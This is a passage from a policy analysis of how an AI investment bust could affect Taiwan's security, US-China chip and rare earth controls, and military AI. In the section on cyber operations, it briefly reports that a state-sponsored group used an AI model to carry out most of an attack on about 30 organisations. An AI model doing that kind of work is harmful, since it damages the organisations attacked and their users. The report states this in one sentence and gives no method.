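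Analysts who ranked the main risks for 2026 disagreed about Taiwan. Former US intelligence forecasters left it out of the Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* because they thought tensions were unlikely to rise far enough after a summit between Trump and Xi. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, ranked the Taiwan Strait first. The Chinese experts it consulted saw three dangers coming together: moves towards independence by Taiwan's government, more American arms sales and official contacts, and Japan's growing involvement.

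Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. CISS ranked threats to China by a score that combined probability with severity, controllability and links to other risks, so a war could rank first even if it was unlikely. Events in 2026 have mostly favoured Stimson's forecast. CISS expected American politicians to play the "Taiwan card" as the midterms approached, but the White House held up an arms sale during those months.

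### Taiwan as a bargaining chip

In *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues that Taiwan could lose much of its American support after an AI bust in the United States. A recession would push American politicians to seek more business with China, whose economy is more than 20 times the size of Taiwan's. China would want something in return, such as looser chip controls or weaker support for Taiwan. A glut of chips would also make Taiwan's main export less valuable, so its government would have less to offer Washington. Webster thinks American leaders would be tempted to trade Taiwan away because American policy has become transactional and some policymakers have little attachment to Taiwan's democracy.

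Trump has already bargained with support for Taiwan, without a slump. Congress informally cleared an arms package worth about $14 billion in January 2026, but the White House had still not sent the formal notification by early November, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. The package includes Patriot missiles and a radar system that Taiwan wants for a new air defence network (eNCA, *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?*, 2026). Finley's *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (2026) reported that the United States paused the sale after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, and that Trump called such sales a "very good negotiating chip". According to the US ambassador to China, Trump also asked Xi whether he would like to buy American weapons.

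The administration also has a military reason for the delay. Officials said in May that they were checking whether American stockpiles were large enough for the war with Iran. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sales had to be balanced against America's own needs. Diplomacy may be a factor too. Analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might wait because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year.

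So far Trump has delayed weapons but has not changed the official American position. In September Xi urged him to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, rather than just not support it. Trump did not agree, and he was still using the older wording in Shenzhen in November. *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (Wu, 2026) reported that Taiwan's defence minister had received no notice of a change in policy and that talks on individual deals were continuing. Xi will have more chances to press the point, because the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua.

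Webster is therefore right that an American president might bargain over Taiwan, but Trump did so without a slump, when unemployment was about 4%. A slump would probably make him willing to give up more. A promise to "oppose" independence would cost the US government no money, and a president desperate for Chinese purchases and calm markets might consider it a small concession.

American behaviour in the last deep slump counts against Webster's argument. The German Marshall Fund lists earlier interruptions to arms sales to Taiwan in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. President George W. Bush ended the second by approving about $6.5 billion of weapons in October 2008, less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, although he needed China's cooperation in the crisis. President Barack Obama approved about $6.4 billion more in January 2010, when unemployment was close to 10%. The longest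 interruption, from 2011, came while the economy was recovering. But China was weaker then than it is now, and neither president had publicly described the weapons as something to bargain with.

Webster is only partly right about the value of Taiwan's chips. A glut would lower their price, but it would not create another company that could make them. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that companies changing chip suppliers must also alter their software design and certification, which can take a long time. A glut would mainly extend how long Americans could manage without new deliveries. Suppose US companies use 100,000 advanced chips a month and hold one month's supply. If a bust halved their needs and left another 200,000 chips unused, they could last six months. A president might then feel less pressure to send the navy to reopen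 Taiwan's ports.

Chinese leaders might use an American slump to seek a larger concession. Continuum Economics, a consultancy, suggests that Xi could ask Trump for an understanding that unification will eventually happen. Seeking this would do China far less damage than a blockade, and a later president would find the understanding hard to undo completely.

They might also come to doubt that the United States would fight. In 2025, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth promised that American forces would "fight and win" if deterrence failed. Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean* points out that he did not mention Taiwan on stage a year later. A recession would make such omissions look more significant, perhaps misleadingly, since an attack that killed Americans could still rally the public.

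### What a conflict would cost

In February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five scenarios for Taiwan, ranging from rapprochement to a US-China war. It estimated that the war would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gave the losses by country. The blockade figures below come from an earlier version of the exercise, published in January 2024.

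| Economy | Loss of output in the first year of a blockade (2024 estimate) | Loss in the first year of a US-China war (February 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12% | 40% |
| China | 9% | 11% |
| United States | 3% | 6.6% |
| World | 5% | 9.6% |

These estimates change a good deal between versions. By June 2026 Bloomberg had lowered its estimate of the world's loss from a war to just over 8%, according to CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球* (2026), so the February figures for each country may be too high. Bloomberg's estimate of China's loss was almost 17% in 2024 and has since fallen by about a third. If Chinese officials have lowered their own estimates similarly, the expected loss deters them less than it did.

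Even so, either government would lose far more from a war than from the slump it was trying to escape. In Bloomberg's models, an AI crash would take 1.5 percentage points off American growth, and a war over Taiwan would cost the United States more than four times as much.

### A slump in China

A slump in China would make a success over Taiwan more valuable to Xi if, as Carpenter argued, the Party needs another source of support when it can no longer deliver growth. Xi might be able to present something short of conquest as progress, such as an agreement signed by Taiwan's government or foreign ships submitting to Chinese inspection.

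A slump would also make a move against Taiwan harder for China to afford. Continuum Economics expects Western sanctions after a blockade and harsher ones after an invasion. China's own trade would suffer too. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) reports a CSIS finding that nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, including a third of the country's imports. Chinese companies also ship goods through the strait between the south and north of the country, and sending them from Guangzhou to Tianjin by land can cost about three times as much.

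Capital flight, in which savers and companies rush to move their money abroad, is another danger. China's foreign reserves fell by about $1 trillion between mid-2014 and early 2017, partly because the central bank was supporting the currency while money left the country. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Chinese officials would have to assume that they could lose access to much of their own reserves in a conflict over Taiwan, when they were already using them to deal with the slump.

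A slump could make Xi more or less likely to act against Taiwan, depending on how much it raised his gain from success and his loss from sanctions and reduced trade. Suppose he would gain 40 points from a success and lose 50 from a failure, and would lose another 10 from sanctions and reduced trade either way. He would gain on average only if his chance of success were above (50 + 10)/(40 + 50), or 67%. If a slump raised the gain from success to 60 and the loss from sanctions and reduced trade to 30, he would need a 73% chance, so he would be less likely to act. If that loss rose only to 15, he would need 59%, and the slump would make him more likely to act.

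The deterrent effect of sanctions would depend on where the slump began. If it began in China's property sector, exports would be the main remaining source of growth, so the threat of losing them would be a stronger deterrent. If it came from abroad and other countries had responded with tariffs, China would already have lost many of its customers and would have less to lose from sanctions.

The United States might also release the delayed weapons during a Chinese slump, because a president whose own economy was healthy would care less about Chinese purchases. The German Marshall Fund argues that China sees the delay as proof of its influence over American arms sales, and that the longer the delay lasts, the angrier China will be when it ends. Chinese leaders might also see a release during a slump as the kind of pressure that Fravel thinks has provoked them before. Sending the weapons in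 smaller batches, which an American official told AFP had become much more likely, might soften the reaction.

### What China could start, stop and control

A government in economic trouble would probably prefer a step that costs little and that it can end without embarrassment, such as grey-zone pressure. On 17 January 2026, a Chinese military drone entered the airspace over Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, for the first time. It stayed for a few minutes while Taiwan radioed warnings, and China called the flight normal training (Leonard, 2026, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*). China could stop such flights at any time without seeming to retreat, because it never announced a campaign.

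Accidents are harder to control. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Both governments wanted to settle the matter, but leaders who needed someone to blame for a slump might be slower to settle a similar incident.

A quarantine would be a bigger step, but China could still start small. Its coast guard could order a few ships bound for one Taiwanese port to stop for customs inspection, then declare the operation complete whenever it liked. The policy researcher 魯 (2026) argues in *十兆美元的戰爭* that measures like these could disrupt Taiwan's energy supply and trade without a landing, and that outsiders might struggle to tell law enforcement from a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so even a short interruption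 would hurt.

China would have much less control over how others responded to a quarantine. If a captain refused to stop, the coast guard would have to board the ship by force or let it pass. The US Navy might also escort merchant ships. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a conflict of several weeks in which the escorts pass without incident, but even in this mild case it assumes that dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die. 魯 notes that shipping lines and insurers adjust routes and prices well before anyone fires a missile, and they might stay cautious long after the inspections ended. For a Chinese government in a slump, a quarantine would be the most tempting step beyond its present pressure, and it would be easy to misjudge.

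魯 thinks a blockade would cost less than a landing and be easier to begin. But it would be much harder to stop than a quarantine. If China lifted a blockade without winning a concession, everyone would see that it had failed, but each week it continued would bring more sanctions and lost trade.

A blockade would also leave the American president to decide whether to break it by force. An American slump might persuade Chinese leaders that he would not do so. But a Chinese slump would make it harder for them to wait for Taiwan to give in, so an American slump seems more likely than a Chinese one to encourage a blockade.

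An invasion is the least plausible response to a slump. Satellites would detect months of preparation, so investors would start moving their money before any troops landed. The army would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, and a purge has removed some of its most experienced commanders. Once troops landed, the government could not call off the operation without accepting defeat. China's leaders might still invade if they thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good, for instance after a formal declaration of independence, but a recession alone would give them little reason to.

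### Taiwan's own position

An AI bust would weaken Taiwan even if nobody tried to bargain over the island. According to Webster, the chip industry made up 13–15% of Taiwan's GDP in 2023, before the boom. It employs about 317,000 people, or 3% of the workforce. Because so few people work in the industry, much of the damage would reach other households through lower share prices and tax revenue.

Lower revenue would make it harder for the government to pay for its planned increase in defence spending, from 1.9% of GDP in 2021 to 5% by 2030. Because the target is a share of GDP, it would also provide about 4% less money if output were 4% lower, as in Bloomberg's model of an AI crash. The government could borrow to make up the difference, but the law limits its debt to 40.6% of GDP. Webster thinks this limit is inappropriate for a country facing such a threat.

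Taiwan's politicians were already divided over defence spending. President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) does not control parliament. In November 2025 he asked for about $40 billion in special defence funding, and in May 2026, after months of dispute, parliament approved $25 billion. The German Marshall Fund says the American delay has deepened this fight. Opposition politicians can ask why Taiwan should set aside money for weapons that the United States may not send, and in a slump they could add that unemployed workers need the money more.

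The DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts in local elections on 28 November, up from five in 2022, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*. The Kuomintang, the main opposition party, which favours closer ties with China, won 11 and kept Taipei and New Taipei. Ha thinks the result makes a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections more likely. Local elections are an unreliable guide, though, since the DPP won the presidency in January 2024, little more than a year after doing badly in the 2022 local elections.

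Chinese leaders have a reason to be patient if they expect Taiwanese voters to choose a friendlier president in January 2028. The local results make that outcome a little less likely, but an AI bust in 2027 could make it more likely, because voters might blame the DPP for the damage. A bust in early 2028, when Perkins expects the boom to end, would probably come too late to affect the vote. If the DPP won, its new president would take office that May with Taiwan's economy shrinking and the United States entering a recession during its own election campaign.

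## What a slump would change for chips

An AI investment bust would leave American chipmakers with chips they could not sell, and China is the largest market closed to their best products. The bust would also leave many voters looking for someone to blame. A president could help the chipmakers by loosening export controls or please the voters by getting tougher on Chinese trade, and could do much of either without Congress. The result would depend partly on what each country can withhold from the other.

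### Who can cut off whom

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. A chip needs an American design, TSMC's factories, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Most of that memory comes from two South Korean companies. China's leverage is earlier in the supply chain, in the materials.

| Part of the chain | Main suppliers | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
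| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD and a few mostly American software companies | China |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan | Both countries |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | China, under US rules |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands, and American and Japanese companies | China |
| Rare earths and magnets | China, which refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths | The United States and its allies |

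The US government can also control foreign factories, because its export rules cover many goods that companies abroad make with American technology. In 2020 it used this power to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. But it needs some cooperation from allies, and a bust would make them less willing to help. Chinese customers bought about a third of ASML's machines in 2025. If orders from elsewhere collapsed, a ban on sales to China would cost the Dutch far more than it would in a boom.

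China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths in April 2025. The resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that May because it lacked magnets. Such restrictions cost China little, since its rare earth exports earned about half a billion dollars in 2024, an amount Nvidia now takes in within half a day.

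A slump would slightly weaken the threat of a magnet cutoff, because factories use fewer magnets when they produce less. A carmaker with six weeks' supply at full production has 12 weeks' supply at half speed. Even then, a cutoff would work faster than American chip controls.

### Controls and truces in 2025 and 2026

Both governments tightened and loosened their controls several times in 20 months.

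| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip; China requires licences for several rare earths |
| August 2025 | The US licenses the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue from China |
| September–October 2025 | The US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries; China greatly widens its rare earth controls |
| November 2025 | Both governments suspend those two measures for a year |
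| January 2026 | The US agrees to consider sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case |
| May 2026 | The US states that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are |
| June 2026 | The US uses export controls on AI models; China puts 10 US companies on its export control list |
| November 2026 | Both governments extend the truce to 10 January 2027; the US restricts Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres |

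The Commerce Department made the January 2026 change in a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales. Now an exporter could win approval by certifying that American customers would not wait longer for chips and that total shipments of the product to China would stay below half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips.

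Washington approved chip sales to 10 Chinese companies and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

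Meanwhile, other American rules were getting stricter. Guidance issued on 31 May confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it operates outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The November rule went further and covered Chinese customers who rent chips over the internet. According to the South Korean site iNews24, a foreign data centre needs a licence if it offers Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling in the January rule.

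The truce is short. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that both governments formalised the extension on 9 November. China then extended a separate suspension of mineral controls on 24 November. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives the end date of that suspension as 27 January in one place and the end of 2027 in another. The January date is more likely because it would add two months, as the rare earth extension did. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline.

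### One round of the 2025 exchange

The dispute of autumn 2025 shows how quickly controls can escalate. Until then, a Chinese company on the American blacklist could often buy restricted goods through a subsidiary that was not on it. On 29 September the US government introduced the "affiliates rule", which applied the same limits to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, adding thousands of companies overnight.

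On 9 October China replied with much wider rare earth controls. From 1 December, foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The rule might have covered a Dutch chipmaking machine or a Korean memory chip. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China also put controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

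The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on critical software, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7%. Neither threat took effect, because Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Under the deal, summarised in *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year. In return, China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which in effect lifted some limits that dated from 2023.

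The affiliates rule had lasted six weeks. Each government had given up its newest measure and kept its older ones, including the American chip controls of 2022 and the Chinese licences of April 2025. But the United States had traded away a rule it justified on national security grounds, so Chinese officials have some reason to think that threatening to restrict rare earths will work again. They might expect it to work better during an American slump, when a president would be more anxious to avoid another bad day on the stock market.

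### Controls on AI models

American officials have applied export law to AI models as well as chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, created worldwide controls on the weights of advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

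The government had already used its export-control powers for another purpose. Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

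A control on models can take effect within hours, whereas a control on chips doesn't stop buyers from using the ones they already have. A model control could also seriously damage a company in a slump. Suppose a developer takes in $1 billion a week, half of it from its newest models. Withdrawing them for 19 days would cost it about $1.4 billion. Investors would probably cover the loss in a boom, but a developer that was running out of money might fail. An administration that wanted American companies to stay ahead of China would therefore have to use model controls more carefully in a slump.

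### Why a bust would loosen chip controls

Nvidia's experience with the H20 is a small example of how unsold chips can affect policy. When the United States began requiring a licence to export the chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia had a large stock made for that market that it could not easily sell elsewhere, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, pressed the administration to reverse the decision. By August Nvidia had its licences, in exchange for giving the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

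Webster cites this deal in his War on the Rocks article as evidence that a bust would strengthen calls for looser controls. He also notes that one chipmaker timed a major Washington conference to fall just before Trump met Xi in 2025. Before that meeting, Trump had talked publicly about selling China a downgraded version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's best line of chips, but he backed away after his advisers and members of Congress objected. Webster feared that the H200 would be next. Less than two weeks after his article appeared, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, even though no bust had occurred.

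A glut would greatly increase what chipmakers could gain from permission to export to China. In a boom, Nvidia could sell the same chips to American customers at a similar price. Suppose that in a bust it holds 100,000 chips that would fetch only $5,000 each at home, or $500 million in total, while Chinese buyers offer $20,000 each. After paying the government 25%, Nvidia would keep $1.5 billion, so permission to export would be worth $1 billion to the company. The government would collect $500 million and could present the deal as saving American jobs.

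A glut would also make it easier for exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, as the January rule requires. Other conditions would restrict sales more. The rule covers only chips up to roughly the strength of the H200, while most of the unsold stock would probably be newer and stronger. Sales to China are also capped at half of American purchases, so the H200 cap would stop rising if American customers stopped buying the chip. Chipmakers would therefore still need to lobby the president to raise the limits.

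Enforcement would also become harder. Bankrupt data-centre owners and their lenders would need to sell chips quickly, and smugglers could buy them cheaply and profit if prices were higher in China. Data-centre operators in Malaysia or Thailand with idle machines would have a stronger reason to look for Chinese tenants.

### The case for selling

Chipmakers have an interest in selling to China, but they also have reasonable arguments for it. They say that sales of less advanced chips support an important American industry, and that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang's remark in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His argument would be stronger in a bust, when lost sales could force a chipmaker to cut research on its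 next generation of chips.

Selling might also reduce the risk of conflict, by the reasoning Copeland applied to Japan and the 1941 oil embargo. Regular sales of older chips might persuade Chinese leaders that the United States did not mean to hold their economy back permanently.

Webster rejects the argument about dependence. He writes that in cars, batteries and solar panels, China acquired foreign technology, used its scale to cut costs and then drove foreign competitors out. He expects it to do the same with chips. He also warns that weaker chips could still help refine powerful models, and that the H200 has more than nine times the performance allowed by the controls in force when he wrote.

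Later evidence supports him on dependence. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and restricted imports of the H200 in 2026. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong.

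This also weakens Webster's warning that a bust would let China buy its way to the lead. Chinese internet companies want the chips, and several have obtained about 10,000 each, but their government is protecting its own chipmakers. Cheap American chips would threaten those chipmakers even more. Beijing might block most imports unless it judged falling behind in AI to be the greater danger.

### Whether downturns increase protectionism

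The best-known example of protectionism in a slump is the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, which the United States adopted in June 1930. The average American duty on goods subject to tariffs rose from about 40% of their value in 1929 to about 59% in 1932. But the House of Representatives had passed its version of the bill in May 1929, five months before the stock market crash, so the slump did not start the process. The economic historian Douglas Irwin explains in *Peddling Protectionism* (2011) that falling prices caused much of the rise, because many duties were fixed sums. A $4 duty on a $10 item is 40% of the price, but it becomes 59% if the price falls to $6.80.

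*The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, O'Rourke and Wandschneider, 2022) estimates that American exports to countries that retaliated against the tariff fell by around 30%. World trade fell by about a third between 1929 and 1932. Jakob Madsen (2001) attributed 14 percentage points of that fall to lower incomes and 19 to trade barriers, some of which had become heavier only because prices fell.

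Governments behaved differently after 2008. Kee, Neagu and Nicita (2013), in *Is Protectionism on the Rise?*, found no widespread increase in tariffs, and found that new tariffs and anti-dumping duties explained less than 2% of the collapse in world trade. Bown and Crowley (2013) found that from 1988 to 2008, higher unemployment led the United States, the European Union and three other economies to impose more temporary trade barriers. On that pattern, new barriers in the crisis should have covered about an extra 15 percentage points of US and EU imports, but they covered far less. The economist Andrew Rose studied more than 60 countries over 30 years and found that protectionism no longer rises systematically in recessions.

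A likely reason is that governments now have other remedies. Eichengreen and Irwin (2010) found that in the 1930s, countries that stayed on the gold standard, and so could not devalue their currencies or freely cut interest rates, raised trade barriers more than countries that left it. In the next slump, the American government would be less constrained than the countries that stayed, but it would have less room to respond than it had in 2008, so the restraint of those years may be a slightly optimistic guide.

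In September 2009, with American unemployment near 10%, President Obama put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres, and China later imposed duties on American chicken. Hufbauer and Lowry (2012), of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, estimated that the tariff saved at most 1,200 jobs and cost American consumers about $900,000 per job saved. Neither government let the dispute spread much further.

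All of this research concerns imports, but chip controls limit exports. Governments usually restrict imports when goods are plentiful and exports when goods are scarce. In an AI bust, chips would be plentiful, so protecting American industry would favour selling more of them to China while keeping out Chinese cars, electronics and perhaps AI models, whose low prices would hurt struggling American developers most. But a president who blames China for destroying American jobs cannot easily approve selling it advanced technology. China could also retaliate against new import barriers by restricting rare earths again, which would bring chips back into the dispute.

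### Which pull was stronger in 2025 and 2026

A slump caused neither the loosening nor the tightening of these two years. American unemployment stayed near 4%, and there was no chip glut. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up 2% of that, and the company's forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter excluded them.

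The main decisions to loosen chip controls followed lobbying or Chinese pressure over rare earths. Decisions to tighten them usually had a security or political motive. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) linked the November rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and to pressure on its secretary, Howard Lutnick. It also noted that Trump often takes punitive action on technology just before meeting Xi, which suggests that some of these measures are partly bargaining tools.

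Washington loosened the official rules substantially, since the H200 is a far stronger chip than the H20. But fewer chips reached China than the rules allowed, mainly because Beijing refused most of what Washington offered. By December 2026, the pressure in Washington to tighten controls was stronger than the pressure to loosen them. Huang's departure had removed the industry's most effective lobbyist, and Technopolis News reported that Nvidia had set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security.

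A bust would probably reverse that balance for older chips. If Nvidia's quarterly revenue halved to about $58 billion, a Chinese market worth $10 billion a quarter would equal 17% of it, which is no longer a trivial share. The espionage scandal would fade, and unsold chips would lose value every month. Congress would put up the strongest resistance, and it could take the decision away from the president. Webster proposes a law that would set a minimum level of controls and require lawmakers to approve any substantial loosening. Congress could pass it more easily before a bust than during one.

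A slump in China would make its government more dependent on exports, and so probably more reluctant to be the first to restrict rare earths. It would probably still retaliate if the United States imposed new controls, because retaliation in 2025 brought a settlement within weeks. If Chinese factories also sent their surplus into a weak American market, the older pattern of protectionism could return.

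## What a slump would change for military AI

Armed forces would still want AI after an investment bust, and companies that had lost other customers would be eager to supply it. A slump could therefore speed up the spread of AI through the American and Chinese armed forces. But tax revenue would fall, and defence budgets have sometimes fallen with it.

### What armed forces use AI for

The best-documented military use of AI is choosing targets. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. It helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

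Many teams worked at the same time, so these figures do not show how long a person spent checking each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, calls that time "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

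The speed of the strikes did not win the war either. By July the American commander had reportedly struck most of the targets on his list, but Iran was still fighting. Feldstein thinks leaders have mistaken the pace of strikes for victory. That mistake would be dangerous in a slump, because a leader who overestimates the chance of winning is more likely to gamble on a war.

Drones are the second main use. In August 2026 Taiwan's parliament passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion (about $7.5 billion) for unmanned aircraft and boats. The Cabinet had asked for 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 unmanned boats, according to Ha's *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. Parliament passed the opposition's version, which sets no quantities and focuses on building up a domestic drone industry. It also limits spending to NT$40 billion a year, though parliament can approve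 more (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). In September the Cabinet proposed a supplementary budget with NT$55.9 billion for unmanned systems, more than the annual limit (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, September 11, 2026*).

Funding a military system does not guarantee its delivery. Taiwan's defence ministry pushed for a counter-drone system after Chinese drones flew over Kinmen in 2022, but Saunders and Lih (2026), in *Investigation*, found that it had still not delivered one four years later.

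China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and has since made using AI a formal goal of military modernisation. At a parade in September 2025, the army displayed large unmanned submarines and drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets. In *What a helicopter's flight in the Taiwan Strait says about Beijing*, Chung (2026) reports that Chinese forces may be practising attacks that combine drones, helicopters and rocket artillery.

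Cyber operations are the hardest to observe. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. American agencies had warned in 2024 that Chinese hackers had gained access to US power, water and transport systems, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Such access costs little to keep, so neither government would have much reason to give it up in a slump.

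### Why a slump might speed deployment

Defence orders can work as stimulus. The Pentagon is asking Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, which would build government-owned data centres for secret work. The contractors who would lose orders in a bust already know how to build data centres. Members of Congress who would oppose a rescue of AI companies might still vote for a defence programme.

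AI companies would also seek more government work, as Chatham House expects, but the armed forces could not replace their private customers. The four contracts the Pentagon gave American developers in summer 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, about 0.4% of the roughly $200 billion in annual AI revenue that Perkins's figures imply. The Senate draft of the 2027 American defence bill totals about $1.07 trillion, less than half of what Perkins thinks AI companies need to earn each year by 2030.

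Even so, a contract that is small for the industry could keep a single company alive, and that company would have less power to refuse conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had plenty of other customers and could withstand the dispute, but a developer running out of money might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

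James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that computing power is one of the department's biggest challenges. But idle commercial data centres would be of little direct use, because the department cannot train models on secret data in them. A glut would mainly help by making chips cheaper for the government's own sites.

Armed forces could also use machines to save on pay and benefits for service members, which take up $202.9 billion of the draft bill, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, or about 19% of the total. The incentive to do so is weaker in a slump than in a boom, because the armed forces face less competition from private employers for recruits and a government would be reluctant to cut military jobs when unemployment is high. The US Army missed its 2022 recruiting target by about 15,000 soldiers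 when unemployment was low, while every branch met its target in 2009, when unemployment was near 10%.

### Defence budgets in past downturns

American defence spending rose during and after the 2008 crisis, from about $616 billion in fiscal 2008 to $706 billion in 2011, partly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The cuts came later, when Congress turned to the deficit that the crisis had enlarged. Automatic cuts in 2013 took about $37 billion from the Pentagon within a few months, and it sent most of its civilian staff home without pay for six days. By 2015 spending was down to $590 billion, 16% below its peak, though the end of the main fighting in both wars explains part of the fall.

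Research and development funding fell by about a fifth over the same period. But tight budgets also made automation more attractive. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a plan to keep America's military lead through new technology, including robotics and autonomous systems. Project Maven, from which the present system grew, started in 2017. Tight budgets therefore led to the plan, but most of the money arrived after budgets recovered.

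If an AI bust set off the same sequence, military orders would surge in the first two years and pressure for cuts would follow around 2030. Cuts might come sooner this time because the deficit is already large and bond investors are nervous. But the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafted the 2027 bill, wants higher spending every year. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the total at only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

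In the 1930s, governments that felt threatened or wanted conquest rearmed, and others mostly saved money. British defence spending reached its lowest point between the wars in about 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, and rose quickly only after Germany began to rearm. German military spending rose from 1% or 2% of output in 1933 to nearly 20% in 1938. American military spending stayed below 2% of output until 1940, even though unemployment was far higher than after 2008.

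Japan in the 1930s is the clearest example of the danger of military stimulus. From late 1931 the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, borrowed heavily to revive the economy and spent much of the money on the armed forces. The economy recovered quickly, but when Takahashi then tried to restrain military spending, army officers murdered him in February 1936. People come to depend on military orders placed to end a slump, and they may resist cuts when the slump is over.

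China has mostly protected its defence budget from slower growth.

| Year | Economic growth, rounded | Increase in the announced defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9% | 14.9% |
| 2010 | 11% | 7.5% |
| 2020 | 2% | 6.6% |
| 2022 | 3% | 7.1% |
| 2024 | 5% | 7.2% |
| 2025 | 5% | 7.2% |
| 2026 | 5% (first three quarters) | 7.0% |

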